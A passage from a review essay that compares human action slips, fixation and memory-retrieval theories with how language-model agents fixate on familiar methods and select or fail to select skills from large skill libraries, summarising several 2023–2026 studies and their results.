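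The task and the amount of practice were the same in both conditions, so the design isolates the effect of when the interruption came. It also separates the cause of an error from where it appears, since a distraction can cause an error that becomes visible only several steps later. But many errors in coffee making, such as adding sugar twice, come from losing one's place in the right routine, so the experiment is less direct evidence about how people come to start the wrong one.

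People can also act on an intention after being told it no longer applies. In *Whoops, I Did It Again*, Scullin, Bugg and McDaniel (2012) tested prospective memory, which is memory for things one intends to do later. They asked younger and older adults to press the Q key whenever they saw a particular word, such as "corn" or "dancer", while doing another task. They then told participants that they no longer needed to press Q. When the cue words appeared again in a task that involved deciding whether strings of letters were real words, some people pressed Q anyway, which psychologists call a commission error. Older adults did so more often, although the two age groups had remembered the original instruction about equally well.

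Participants had not spent days practising the Q press, and they were clearly told to stop, so the design isolates a failure to deactivate the intention. Habit is also an unlikely explanation because a follow-up study by Bugg and Scullin (2013) found more commission errors among people who had never had a chance to carry out the intention than among people who had already done so several times. For agents, the closest parallel is a skill that stays loaded after its job is done. If agents showed the same pattern, a skill that was loaded but never used could cause as much trouble as one used often.

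Novick (1988), in *Analogical Transfer, Problem Similarity, and Expertise*, studied superficial cues. She compared students with high and lower scores on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college entrance test, and treated them as experts and novices. In one problem, a marching band has between 45 and 200 members. Rows of 12, 8 or 3 leave one person over, and rows of 5 leave nobody. The smallest number divisible by 12, 8 and 3 is 24, so the size of the band is one more than a multiple of 24. Of the possible sizes, 49, 73, 97, 121, 145, 169 and 193, only 145 is divisible by 5.

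Some students first studied a problem that had a different story from the test problem but needed the same method, and experts were more likely than novices to reuse that method. Others first studied a problem that had a similar story but needed a different method, and this misled novices more than experts. Neither group had practised the wrong method much, so the similar story was enough to bring it to mind. An embedding search makes much the same error when it ranks the procedure "issue a refund" first for a policy question.

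### Fixation in language models

A language model can pick up a favoured method from its training or from earlier turns in the same session. Luchins's own jar problems would be a poor test of either, because the model's training text probably includes descriptions of the experiment and its result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested models on Solomon Asch's conformity study, in which people hear several others give an obviously wrong answer about the lengths of some lines. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group when the prompt presented the situation as a routine task, but did so on 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the experiment. Two Llama models barely changed. Bose did not test fixation, but the result is a good reason to use new problems and a neutral description.

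*Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of fixation, now mainly of historical interest. It used puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which contestants sort 16 clues into four groups and some clues seem to fit more than one. GPT-4 solved at most 7 of 494 puzzles, while the show's contestants solved 285. GPT-4's best score rose to 68 when the researchers mixed groups from different puzzles, which removed many of the false leads, and to 471 when they built groups from simple categories and synonyms. However, the simplest version also required far less knowledge of British culture. The study also did not reproduce Luchins's design, because the model did not practise a method that later stopped working.

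Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, varied the order of arithmetic problems. Solving 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ? requires adding up the left side and subtracting 3, but 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ? can be solved by cancelling the sevens and adding 5 and 9. If models behaved like the people Luchins tested, starting with problems that need the longer method should have made them slower or less accurate on those with a shortcut. It mostly made them more accurate, and the number of steps did not change. Haq and colleagues still saw signs of a mental set because models took more steps when prompted to reason step by step, but the prompt itself explains the extra steps. The experiment is too small to settle the question, with six problems of each type and three models, which are now old.

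The evidence for fixation on methods learned in training is stronger. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles so that the familiar solution no longer worked. One was Fibonacci's puzzle about rabbits that multiply every month, altered to make the rabbits permanently infertile. A reasoning model interpreted this as temporary infertility and calculated the usual sequence. To separate such errors from misreading, the researchers also calculated accuracy using only runs whose early reasoning reflected the altered condition. On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B got 74% of these runs right with extended reasoning switched off and 38% with it on. The other reasoning models also did worse than their base versions, though some only slightly.

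Hardwick and colleagues found the opposite in people, who returned to the old response when they had less time. Cutting a model's reasoning short is not a remedy either. A tight limit raised Qwen3-32B's score on altered problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, from 33% to 54%, but lowered its score on the original problems from 75% to 31%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones, but they show that a model can reason before using a procedure and still fail to notice that the procedure doesn't fit.

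Newer models can make similar errors without extended reasoning. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 30 well-known riddles and on altered versions with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The trick is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. The 100 human participants scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. About nine in ten of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from treating the riddle as if it had a trick. The models got the altered version wrong more often when they had memorised the original better.

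The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because many of the riddles were evidently in the models' training data, whereas the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle. Someone who knew the cowboy riddle by heart might also answer "the horse" without noticing the change. The models also differed a good deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered most of the altered riddles literally, while each of the others answered more than a third as if they contained a trick. Fixation also appears in medical questions. *MedEinst* (2026) reports that frontier models with high baseline accuracy still relied heavily on statistical shortcuts in diagnosis.

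Agents can also become fixed on a routine within a session. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, adapted the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) had already reported human-level performance on the original test. Ye's agents did scheduling tasks over 90 turns with three groups of interchangeable tools, each with its own skill. Only one group was reliable at a time, and agents could detect a change only through failed calls. At the second change, Ye split each run into three branches with the same history. The reliable group stayed the same in the first branch, an earlier group became reliable again in the second, and a group that had never worked before became reliable in the third.

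| Model | Turns completed, no change | Turns completed, return to an earlier group | Turns completed, switch to a new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

All four models did worst when they had to adopt a group of tools that had never worked before. Because the branches shared a history, the change must account for most of the drop. As in the water-jar experiments, earlier success shaped the later choice, but here the old tools had stopped working and the agents received error messages. GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, did best partly because it kept calling the other groups alongside the reliable one. Ye counted such turns as complete. The extra calls could do harm with tools that send money or delete files, so an agent could have a high completion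 rate despite many needless activations.

Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. Without it, GPT-5.5 had entirely missed the change to a new group on 18% of turns and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 36%. The instruction reduced both rates to zero. It helped the two weaker models little, and MiMo-V2.5's rate rose from 34% to 44%. The "Don't be blind" warning had similarly mixed results among Luchins's solvers.

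A long session could also make an agent less flexible simply because it has more text to process. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) controls for this by comparing search agents that start with a record of dead-end work with agents that start with a neutral history of similar length. The results suggest that the dead-end work itself helps keep agents on an unproductive path. In a related test, agents started from a wrong hypothesis, and the effect differed between models. Some models retrieved less of the evidence against the hypothesis, some opened less of it, and some opened it and still gave the wrong answer.

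## Theories of why one routine wins over another

Practice, haste, interruptions and misleading resemblance can each lead a person into the wrong routine. A theory of the error has to explain how these influences combine to start one routine instead of another. Theories of action control describe how people carry out familiar sequences of steps, and theories of memory describe how a cue brings one stored item to mind instead of another. AI researchers ran into related problems in the 1980s, when they built programs that wrote their own rules and some of those rules fired in too many situations.

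### Competition between schemas

Norman and the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice published the best-known theory of action control in 1986. In it, a system called contention scheduling runs routine behaviour through the schemas Norman had used to explain slips. A schema's activation rises when the surroundings match its triggers or when a larger schema that contains it is already in control. For example, making coffee activates adding sugar, which activates picking up a spoon. Schemas that need the same hands inhibit each other, and a schema takes control once its activation passes a threshold.

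A second system, the supervisory system, deals with plans and unfamiliar situations. It can influence behaviour only by raising or lowering the activation of schemas. On a day off, a driver's supervisory system has to keep supporting the turn towards the shops while the familiar junction activates the turn towards work. If the driver starts thinking about something else, that support stops and the driver turns towards work. This would explain why Reason's diarists gave a median rating of 6 out of 7 for how distracted they had been when they slipped.

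Cooper and Shallice (2000), in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, turned what had been a purely verbal theory into a program that simulates making instant coffee. The program has 22 schemas and a breakfast tray with 13 objects. Each schema has an activation between 0 and 1, which the program updates on every cycle according to five influences: support from a larger schema, triggering by objects, self-excitation, inhibition by competitors and random noise. A schema takes control when its activation passes 0.6. In a typical run, the program makes the coffee in 12 actions without an error.

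Cooper and Shallice then varied the balance between support from above and triggering by objects, running the program 50 times at each of 101 settings. It avoided errors only when the weight on support from above was between 0.75 and 0.95. Below 0.35, it did little but pick things up and put them down, as some patients with frontal brain damage do. With too much self-excitation, it drank from the sugar bowl before it had made the coffee. When support from above and the influence of the surroundings were both too weak, it opened the milk carton and put it down without pouring.

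Cooper and Shallice count drinking from the sugar bowl as a capture error, although it isn't a case of a frequent routine replacing a rarer one. Their program doesn't track how often it uses each schema. Norman and Shallice had suggested that a schema's threshold falls as a person practises it, but the program uses the same fixed threshold for every schema. It therefore shows how the surroundings can override an intention, but doesn't explain why the more frequent routine so often wins.

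### A network without schemas

Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, objected that such programs contain the structure they are supposed to explain, because the programmer put in the schemas by hand. They also doubted that routines divide neatly into separate schemas. For example, a waiter might make coffee for three regular customers, who take no sugar, one spoonful and two. A single schema for adding sugar can't vary the amount, while separate schemas leave out how much the versions have in common.

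Their alternative is a neural network in which no unit stands for "make coffee" or "add sugar". Its inputs are the features of the object being viewed and the object being held, and its output is the next action. Fifty hidden units connect the two, and their activity feeds back into the next step, so the network carries a trace of what it has already done. Botvinick and Plaut trained it on four ways of making coffee and two of making tea. It then made no errors in 300 runs, and a separately trained version learned to serve all three of the waiter's customers.

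To produce slips, they added a little random noise to the hidden units after every action. Most errors then came at the transitions between subtasks, where the network usually performed a whole subtask correctly but at the wrong time. The most common slip in tea making was to add cream, which belonged only to the coffee routine. Adding sugar takes the same steps in both routines, and the network's internal state differs only slightly between them. Noise can push the tea state towards the coffee state without changing the network's actions during those shared steps. Once the sugar is in, the routines diverge and the network adds cream. James's account of people who go to dress for dinner and end up in bed has the same structure.

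Botvinick and Plaut also varied how often the network practised making each drink. The odds of adding cream to tea were 0.02 when tea was five times as common as coffee in training, 0.07 when the two were equally common, and 0.15 when coffee was five times as common. The amount of noise was the same throughout, so the difference came from practice. After more practice with coffee, a smaller distortion of the tea state was enough to trigger the coffee action. This is the most direct account of a capture slip in either model, and it matches Reason's finding that people tend to lapse from a less frequent task into a more frequent one.

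The network also predicted Botvinick and Bylsma's finding that people making coffee slip more after an interruption in the middle of a subtask. While the network adds cream, it has to keep track of whether it has already added sugar, but it doesn't need that information until the cream is in. Its internal states for "sugar added" and "sugar not yet added" are most alike in the middle of the subtask, so noise confuses them most easily then.

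| Error pattern | Cooper and Shallice's program | Botvinick and Plaut's network |
|---|---|---|
| An action from another routine intrudes | Yes, with strong triggering by objects or high self-excitation | Yes, when noise makes two contexts look alike |
| A step or subtask is missing | Yes, with too little activation | Yes |
| A subtask repeats at once | Yes, with high self-excitation or weak inhibition | Yes |
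| A subtask repeats after other subtasks | No | Yes |
| The right action uses the wrong object | Yes, with noise and weak activation of the right object | Not among its slips at low noise |
| The more frequent routine intrudes more often | Not simulated | Yes |

Cooper and Shallice answered in 2006 with further simulations. They argued that people could not be as flexible as they are without explicit schemas and goals that help cause their behaviour. Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, replied that their critics had mistaken superficial implementation details for fundamental theoretical problems.

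Later work favours some role for goals. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory*, a thesis that tested both accounts, reports two experiments in which people readily adapted a routine to changed circumstances, and their choice of action depended on more than which steps had occurred together before. This is hard to explain with a network that learns only from such sequences, though it is less of a problem if the network is meant to explain slips, which occur when a person fails to adapt. *The Goal Circuit Model* (Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal, 2014) combines the two approaches by connecting explicit goals to a network that learns routines. With practice, the routines need less control from the goals, but the goals can still intervene at any point.

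Another account attributes omissions to a goal that is too weak or fades, and captures to a person's failure to suppress a competing goal. Wang and colleagues used this account to generate the errors in their simulated household episodes. In the version that represents impaired people, each subgoal is 20% weaker than the one before, apart from random variation, and the person skips any subgoal whose strength falls below a cut-off. Wang and colleagues set these numbers to match error rates from studies of patients and healthy people, so the episodes do not test the theory.

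### Similarity matching and frequency gambling

In *Human Error* (1990), Reason proposed that two simple processes bring stored knowledge to mind at all three of his levels of performance. Similarity matching finds items that share features with the situation. If one item clearly matches best, it comes to mind. If several match about equally well, frequency gambling picks the one the person has used most often. People therefore tend to err towards the familiar when they lack information or don't attend to the information they have.

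Assuming the most common request is often sensible, and it is an error only when the agent ignores evidence strong enough to make another request more likely. In the earlier shop example, 900 of 1,000 messages asked for a refund, so an agent that assumes the customer wants a refund is right nine times out of ten. But suppose 80% of the 100 policy questions are phrased as general questions and only 5% of the refund requests are. That makes 80 policy questions and 45 refund requests, so a message phrased this way is more likely to be about the policy.

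Reason's theory doesn't specify how much similarity is needed to outweigh a given difference in frequency, so almost any error in favour of a common response fits it. Research on memory offers more precise claims about what makes a cue effective.

### Why a good match can be a poor cue

Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson argued in 1973 that a cue helps people remember something only if they stored the cue along with it, a principle they called encoding specificity. In their experiments, people learned target words alongside weakly related cues, such as "black" with the cue "train". Later, they wrote down words that strong associates such as "white" brought to mind, and often produced "black". They recognised only about a quarter of the targets they had just written down, but recalled nearly two-thirds when they saw the original cues. An agent could similarly miss a procedure described as "reverse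 a settled transaction" when a customer writes "I want my money back", because the description doesn't contain the customer's words.

A cue also becomes less effective as more items share it. Olga and Michael Watkins called this cue overload in 1975. A year earlier, John Anderson had measured a related effect, which he called the fan effect after the links that fan out from a shared concept. His participants memorised sentences such as "A hippie is in the park", with each person and place appearing in one, two or three of them. They took about 1.1 seconds to recognise a sentence whose person and place appeared nowhere else, and about 1.2 seconds when each appeared in three sentences.

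James Nairne combined the two ideas in *The Myth of the Encoding-Retrieval Match* (2002). He argued that the match between a cue and a memory matters less than how well the cue distinguishes that memory from others. Adding a feature to a cue can improve the match, but it doesn't help if every competing memory has the same feature. If the shop's customer adds an order number and a product name to the policy question, the message matches "answer a question about refunds" better, but its match with "issue a refund" may improve just as much. Most of the useful evidence for choosing between the two procedures is in the words "do you", which are a small part of the message.

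### The refund example in ACT-R

Anderson's theory ACT-R puts these effects into one equation. The activation of an item in memory is

A = B + Σ W(S − ln fan)

B is the item's base level, which rises with frequent and recent use. The sum covers all the cues linked to the item. W is the attention each cue receives, S is the maximum strength of a link, and fan is the number of items that share the cue. Frequency gambling corresponds to B, and cue overload corresponds to ln fan.

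Suppose "issue a refund" has a base level of 1.5, "answer a question about refunds" has a base level of 0.5, and S is 2. The message contains two cues, each with a weight of 0.5. The word "refunds" is shared by both procedures, while the question form belongs only to the rarer one, "answer a question about refunds".

| Situation | "Issue a refund" | "Answer a question about refunds" |
|---|---|---|
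| Full attention to both cues | 1.5 + 0.5(2 − ln 2) = 2.15 | 0.5 + 0.5(2 − ln 2) + 0.5(2) = 2.15 |
| Half the attention to the question form | 2.15 | 0.5 + 0.5(2 − ln 2) + 0.25(2) = 1.65 |
| Full attention, but ten procedures share "refunds" | 1.5 + 0.5(2 − ln 10) = 1.35 | 0.5 + 0.5(2 − ln 10) + 0.5(2) = 1.35 |

The message and the two procedures are the same in both cases, and only the attention that one cue receives differs. In the first case, the procedures have equal activation because the distinctive cue exactly offsets the difference in past use. In the second, the frequent procedure leads by 0.5. ACT-R adds random noise to each activation, so the leader doesn't always win. With a lead of d and a noise setting of s, it wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/(s√2))). If s is 0.4, the frequent procedure has about a 71% chance of winning in the second case.

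In the third case, both procedures fall short if ACT-R's retrieval threshold is an activation of 1.5. Assuming that the other eight are weaker still, the model predicts a different error, an omission, because it retrieves nothing below the threshold. With noise, the right procedure, considered alone, would still pass the threshold about 41% of the time, compared with 84% when only two procedures shared the word. Adding procedures that share the word doesn't change either one's chance of beating the other, since it lowers both activations by the same amount.

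The two procedures are evenly matched in the first case because of the numbers chosen. A difference of 1 in base level means one procedure is used about 2.7 times as often as the other, if their uses are spread similarly over time. If the shop's agent issued refunds nine times as often, the difference would be 2.2, and the refund procedure would win about 89% of the time even with full attention to the question form.

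The equation may also not apply to procedures at all. As Ding and colleagues note, cognitive architectures such as ACT-R retrieve facts by their activation but select procedural rules by their utility, an estimate of how well using each rule has worked. A refund rule that required only the word "refund" could still beat a more specific rule if it had led to more success in the past, regardless of how many other rules mentioned refunds.

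The activation equation is still a reasonable model for text skills, because an agent has to find a skill's name and description before following it, and these are facts about a procedure. A script that starts as soon as its conditions hold is closer to an ACT-R rule.

### Triggers in earlier AI systems

Soar, a cognitive architecture that John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell developed in the 1980s, learned new rules from its own problem solving. When it got stuck, it worked on a subproblem, found a result and traced the facts that had led to it. Those facts became the conditions of a new rule, so next time Soar could reach the result directly.

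The three researchers found that some of these rules were overgeneral and fired in situations where the original reasoning would not have reached the same result. One cause was that the trace didn't record the absence of something, even when a result depended on it. Suppose an agent issues a refund because a customer mentions a refund, the order exists and nothing suggests that the customer is only asking about the policy. If the trace contains only the first two facts, the new rule will fire on policy questions too. A workflow drawn only from successful refunds has the same gap, even though the agent was right every time.

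Even a correct rule can be harmful if it takes too long to check. Steven Minton studied this problem around 1990 with PRODIGY, a planning program that learned rules to guide its search. He defined a rule's utility as

utility = (average saving × how often the rule applies) − average cost of checking it

A rule that saves 60 seconds but applies to only one decision in a hundred saves an average of 0.6 seconds per decision. If checking the rule takes one second each time, the program runs faster without it. Minton found that keeping every learned rule could make the program slower than not learning at all. Researchers call this the utility problem. Weber and Taneja report that Soar and ACT-R also performed worse as they accumulated learned rules, and that forgetting some of the rules was the remedy for both. Their own agent design would remove scripts that go unused for a period but always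 keep the version that reasons through the task.

Minton's formula measures time but leaves out the harm from using a rule where it doesn't apply, which can be much larger. If a refund script saves 30 seconds on each genuine request and a mistaken refund takes 20 minutes to reverse, one mistake cancels the savings from 40 correct uses. A procedure that is fast, frequently used and usually right can therefore still not be worth keeping.

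Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, has a formal version of the trigger. In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh defined an option as a reusable course of action with an initiation set, a policy and a termination condition. The initiation set contains the states in which the option may start. Jiang and colleagues point out that this set corresponds to the applicability condition in their definition of a skill.

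An initiation set determines when an option may start, and a separate policy decides whether to start it. An agent can therefore activate an option spuriously because the initiation set is too wide, or because the set is correct but the choice within it is poor. Narrowing the initiation set fixes only the first problem. For example, a shop's agent might be allowed to refund any order that qualifies, including one whose customer has only asked how refunds work.

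An option's starting condition is also defined over states of the world, whereas a skill's condition depends on what the agent can observe. Two customers might both write "Refund on my last order?", one to ask for the money and the other to find out whether it is on its way. A condition that tests only the message will be wrong for one of them. If the order history doesn't show which request is meant either, the agent has to ask. Jiang and colleagues similarly note that older planning languages such as STRIPS list an action's preconditions explicitly but assume that the program has a symbolic description of the world.

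The third part of an option, its termination condition, matters once a routine has started. Weber and Taneja call a script compulsive if it no longer stops when its goal has lost its value. They propose testing this by making the goal worthless in a simulation and checking whether the script stops, an idea they take from the devaluation experiments with animals.

### What the theories predict for agents

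If Nairne is right, a trigger description should emphasise what separates a procedure from its near neighbours. Adding words about refunds to both of the shop's descriptions would improve their match with every message about refunds but would not help the agent choose between the two procedures. Some keyword searches already favour rarer words by weighting each matching word by ln(N/n), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. This equals ln N − ln n, which has the same form as ACT-R's S − ln fan. In a library of 50 procedures, a word that appears in ten of them gets a weight of 1.6, and one that appears in only one gets 3.9.

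ACT-R predicts that crowding makes all the candidates harder to retrieve, so that a person often retrieves nothing. An embedding search has no term for crowding. It compares the request with each description separately, so adding nine more procedures about refunds doesn't change the score of the right one. But if the agent sees only the top five results, the new procedures can push the right one off the list. The search returns nothing only if the designer has set a minimum score, and setting one wouldn't bring the right procedure back. Missed activation in a large library may therefore look like the human effect but have a different cause.

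The effect of frequency also depends on where an agent's routines are stored. A skill in a folder resembles one of Cooper and Shallice's schemas because it is a separate unit that a developer can edit or delete, but it has no base level that rises with use. Habits that a language model acquired in training are more like those of Botvinick and Plaut's network, which are spread over the same connections as everything else the network learned. If the training data contained far more refunds than policy questions, deleting the "issue a refund" skill from the library might not remove the model's tendency to issue one.

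Botvinick and Plaut's account predicts that agents will make errors where two procedures diverge after a shared step, such as looking up an order. Their network makes these errors because it has to compress everything it has done into 50 numbers, which noise then distorts. A language model, by contrast, can usually reread the exact words of the request, so it should be less prone to them. The risk returns when the software around the model replaces a long conversation with a summary. If the summary is only "customer contacted us about a refund", the model can't determine from the summary alone which of the two procedures applies.

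Norman and Shallice's theory predicts fewer slips when a person pays attention. A model's written reasoning isn't a clear equivalent of the theory's supervisory system, because the same model both proposes the routine and checks it. Extended reasoning made some models in the puzzle experiments more likely to return to a familiar solution. Weber and Taneja's design separates automatic from controlled processing, but its reasoning model doesn't run while a script is running. In people, the supervisory system can step in at any point if they notice something is wrong.

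Contention scheduling also assumes that only one of two competing actions can win, because both need the same hands. But an agent can load both refund procedures at once and follow parts of each. It may look up the policy as one procedure requires, then send the money as the other requires.

Finally, ACT-R and Soar separate different kinds of memory and have fixed rules for using each. Ding and colleagues argue that language agents have adopted the terms for these kinds of memory without the boundaries between them. In an ordinary agent, nothing prevents a lesson about how to do a task from overwriting a fact, or an expired permission from authorising a tool call. For example, an agent could store "customers who mention refunds usually want their money" as an observation about past conversations and later treat it as an instruction to pay refunds.

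## Tests of whether agents select the wrong skill

Theories of memory suggest that an agent with a crowded skill library can make two kinds of error. It may choose a skill that resembles the right one, or it may retrieve nothing and work without a skill. Several groups tested for both errors in 2026, mostly with SkillsBench, a set of tasks that each come with the skills an expert considered relevant. They added distractors, which are skills that don't suit the task, and recorded which skills, if any, the agents selected. Some groups found that agents confuse similar skills, while others found that agents seldom open a wrong skill but often stop opening skills at all.

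### Confusion among near neighbours

Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCoach*, tested seven models on 50 tasks that agents rarely complete without the right skills. In one condition, the library held only the skills that a task needed. In another, it also held two unrelated skills and three that looked suitable but did not apply. The selection score is based on F1, a common measure that penalises both missing a right skill and choosing a wrong one:

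F1 = 2 × right skills selected / (skills selected + skills needed)

If a task needs one skill, an agent that selects that skill and one distractor scores 2 × 1 / (2 + 1) = 0.67. An agent that selects only the distractor, or nothing at all, scores 0.

Zhu and colleagues also ran a larger test in which models chose skills without doing the task. A model could list, search and read the skills, then named the ones it would use or declined to use any. The library grew to 50,000 skills, most of them from a public collection. The researchers counted a model's selection as degraded if its F1 score fell by at least 0.10 and stayed down. Collapse meant, in practice, that the model selected none of the right skills for 80% of requests.

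| Model | Score with right skills only | Score with five distractors | Distractors before selection degrades | Distractors before selection collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 100% | 90% | About 195 | No collapse by 50,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 96% | About 55 | No collapse by 50,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 78% | About 45 | About 35,500 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92% | 86% | Unclear, weak from the start | About 21,000 |
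| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88% | 66% | About 27 | About 6,400 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92% | 44% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80% | 44% | Not reported | Not reported |

When the library held only the right skills, there were no wrong skills to select, so scores below 100% reflect missed activation. The further drop with five distractors could come from missed activation or from selecting the wrong skill. Even the models that did not collapse did badly in the largest library, where GPT-5.5 selected none of the right skills for 60% of requests and Opus 4.7 for 40%. The sizes in the last two columns are probably less exact than they look. The failure rates given for these libraries are all multiples of 10%, so each test may have used only about ten requests, in which case the result of a single request could change a threshold substantially.

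The distractors' similarity to the right skills mattered as well as their number. With 50 distractors, GPT-5.5 had an F1 score of 0.84 when the distractors were random and 0.59 when they closely resembled the right skills. Opus 4.7 fell from 0.87 to 0.71 and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 0.70 to 0.46. Scores were in between when the distractors came from the same domain as the task but did not closely resemble the right skill.

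Similar skills are hard to tell apart partly because short descriptions leave out what distinguishes them. In *SkillRouter*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this with search programs, which can read a skill's full text before choosing it. The programs searched 78,361 skills for each of 75 requests, and the researchers counted how often a correct skill ranked first. For a harder version, they had a language model write 780 more distractors, for a total of 79,141 skills.

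To write these distractors, the model kept the subject but changed the problem, kept the technology but changed its use, or described a capability too general for the job. For example, for a request that needed a skill for turning speech into text, one distractor synchronised subtitles with a video, which also involves speech and timing but does not produce a transcript. The 780 additions enlarged the pool by 1% and lowered the search programs' accuracy by 0 to 7 percentage points.

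Hiding the skill's body, the instructions that follow the description, reduced accuracy far more. The best search program without special training ranked a correct skill first for 68% of requests with the body and 24% without it. In this pool, the median description is 21 words long and the median body is 704.

Zheng and colleagues then had a language model read the body of each correct skill and rewrite its description. Using only the new descriptions, the same program reached 61%, so a short description can apparently hold most of the missing information. This result probably overstates the benefit, because the competing skills kept their old descriptions. A search program that Zheng and colleagues trained for this task, and that could read the bodies, reached 74%.

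The remaining 26% is not a rate of spurious activation, because an agent can ignore the top result and all 75 requests had at least one right skill.

*Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026) tests near neighbours more directly, using pairs of skills that offer the same kind of capability. Each pair comes with two requests, and the skill that helps with one is the wrong choice for the other. A system therefore can't do well by always favouring the skill with the more appealing description. The shop's two refund procedures would be one such pair. In one check, a selector that compared the two skills chose correctly in 43 of 64 selected tests, regardless of which skill came first.

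### Agents that stop opening skills

Liu and colleagues tested agents that had to choose skills while doing the work. They gave three open-weight models 82 SkillsBench tasks, always installed the right skills, and added up to 1,000 others from a public marketplace. Each model ran every task three times at each library size. A skill counted as loaded if the agent opened its full instructions.

| Irrelevant skills added | Share of right skills loaded | Runs that loaded no skill | Runs that loaded a wrong skill |
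|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% | 0% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 12.7% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 27.3% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 7.2% |

The last column covers 86 tasks rather than 82, but the difference is too small to affect the pattern. Wrong choices became more common as the library grew, but they could explain only a small part of the decline in correct choices. Agents mostly failed by loading too few skills. The decline also occurred in tasks that needed only one skill, where the share of correct choices fell from 91.9% to 38.0%.

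Stronger models also loaded fewer of the right skills when irrelevant ones were present. On 37 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 loaded 81.3% of the right skills with no irrelevant ones present and 30.9% with 1,000. The share fell from 76.2% to 49.3% for GPT-5.4 and from 77.4% to 43.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 4.6 still completed almost as many tasks, so a developer who checked only the results would hardly have noticed the drop.

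The open-weight models could still recognise most of the right skills. When Liu and colleagues showed them the same task and the same 1,000 irrelevant skills but asked them only to choose, the models selected 73.9% of the right skills. GLM-5 selected 82.5% this way but loaded 20.9% while working on the task.

A masking experiment helped to explain the gap. On ten of the tasks, Liu and colleagues replaced the name, description and file location of every irrelevant skill with meaningless placeholders of about the same length. The share of right skills loaded rose from 18.6% to 63.9%, close to the 73.5% agents reached on the same tasks with no irrelevant skills. Prompt length alone therefore explains little of the decline.

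Masking only the descriptions worked almost as well, raising the share to 63.3%. Masking both names and locations raised it to 51.7%. Agents could then no longer see in the prompt how to load an irrelevant skill, so the descriptions seem to interfere even when the skills are hardly available. Liu and colleagues suggest that each description acts as a small conditional instruction, "use this when...", so an agent with 1,000 skills has to track 1,000 such conditions while it works. They base this explanation on the agents' behaviour and did not look inside the models to check it. The proposed effect also differs from cue overload in people, where the competing memories share a cue, because most of these skills had little to do with the task.

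Telling agents to plan their skill use before starting raised the share to 44.6%, a smaller improvement than masking produced. In one run, GLM-5 wrote that it would load three skills for a cruise-control task, but it loaded only one and failed.

A more effective remedy is preselection, in which a separate step selects up to five skills before the agent starts work and hides the rest. Liu and colleagues tested an embedding search, a language model that read the whole list of descriptions, and a combination of the two. In the combined method, a model writes several search queries, retrieves candidate skills for each and chooses among them. The table shows the results with 1,000 irrelevant skills. A task counts as completed if the agent succeeded in at least one of three runs.

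| Method | Share of right skills loaded | Runs that loaded no skill | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preselection | 27.4% | 51.6% | 38.6% |
| Embedding search | 58.6% | 13.2% | 46.5% |
| Language model | 62.0% | 9.8% | 51.6% |
| Search and language model | 67.1% | 9.1% | 52.8% |

Agents completed 51.6% of the tasks when the library held no irrelevant skills, so the better methods recovered all of the lost performance. With 10,000 irrelevant skills, agents using the combined method still completed 50.4%. Preselection also cut the text processed per run by nearly three quarters, because the agent no longer had to process 1,000 descriptions at every step. But the combined method took a median of 41 seconds before work could start. It also left out some skills that the agent needed, passing on an average of 1.97 of the roughly 2.5 right skills per task.

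Preselection may also increase spurious activation. When a language model preselected skills, 9% to 21% of the skills agents loaded were wrong, depending on the model, compared with 11% to 24% without preselection. Because these proportions are similar and agents loaded more than twice as many right skills after preselection, they probably loaded about twice as many wrong ones too.

Other studies also found that agents often leave suitable skills unopened. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), Claude loaded skills 62% of the time when given a hand-picked set and 44% when it had to search a collection of 34,000. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), agents had 83 skills available for 40 security audits of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Some combinations of model and harness used no skills in any audit, and only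 GPT-5.5 running in Codex used them consistently. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used almost none in any harness, so the difference in use seems to come mainly from the model.

### Why the results differ

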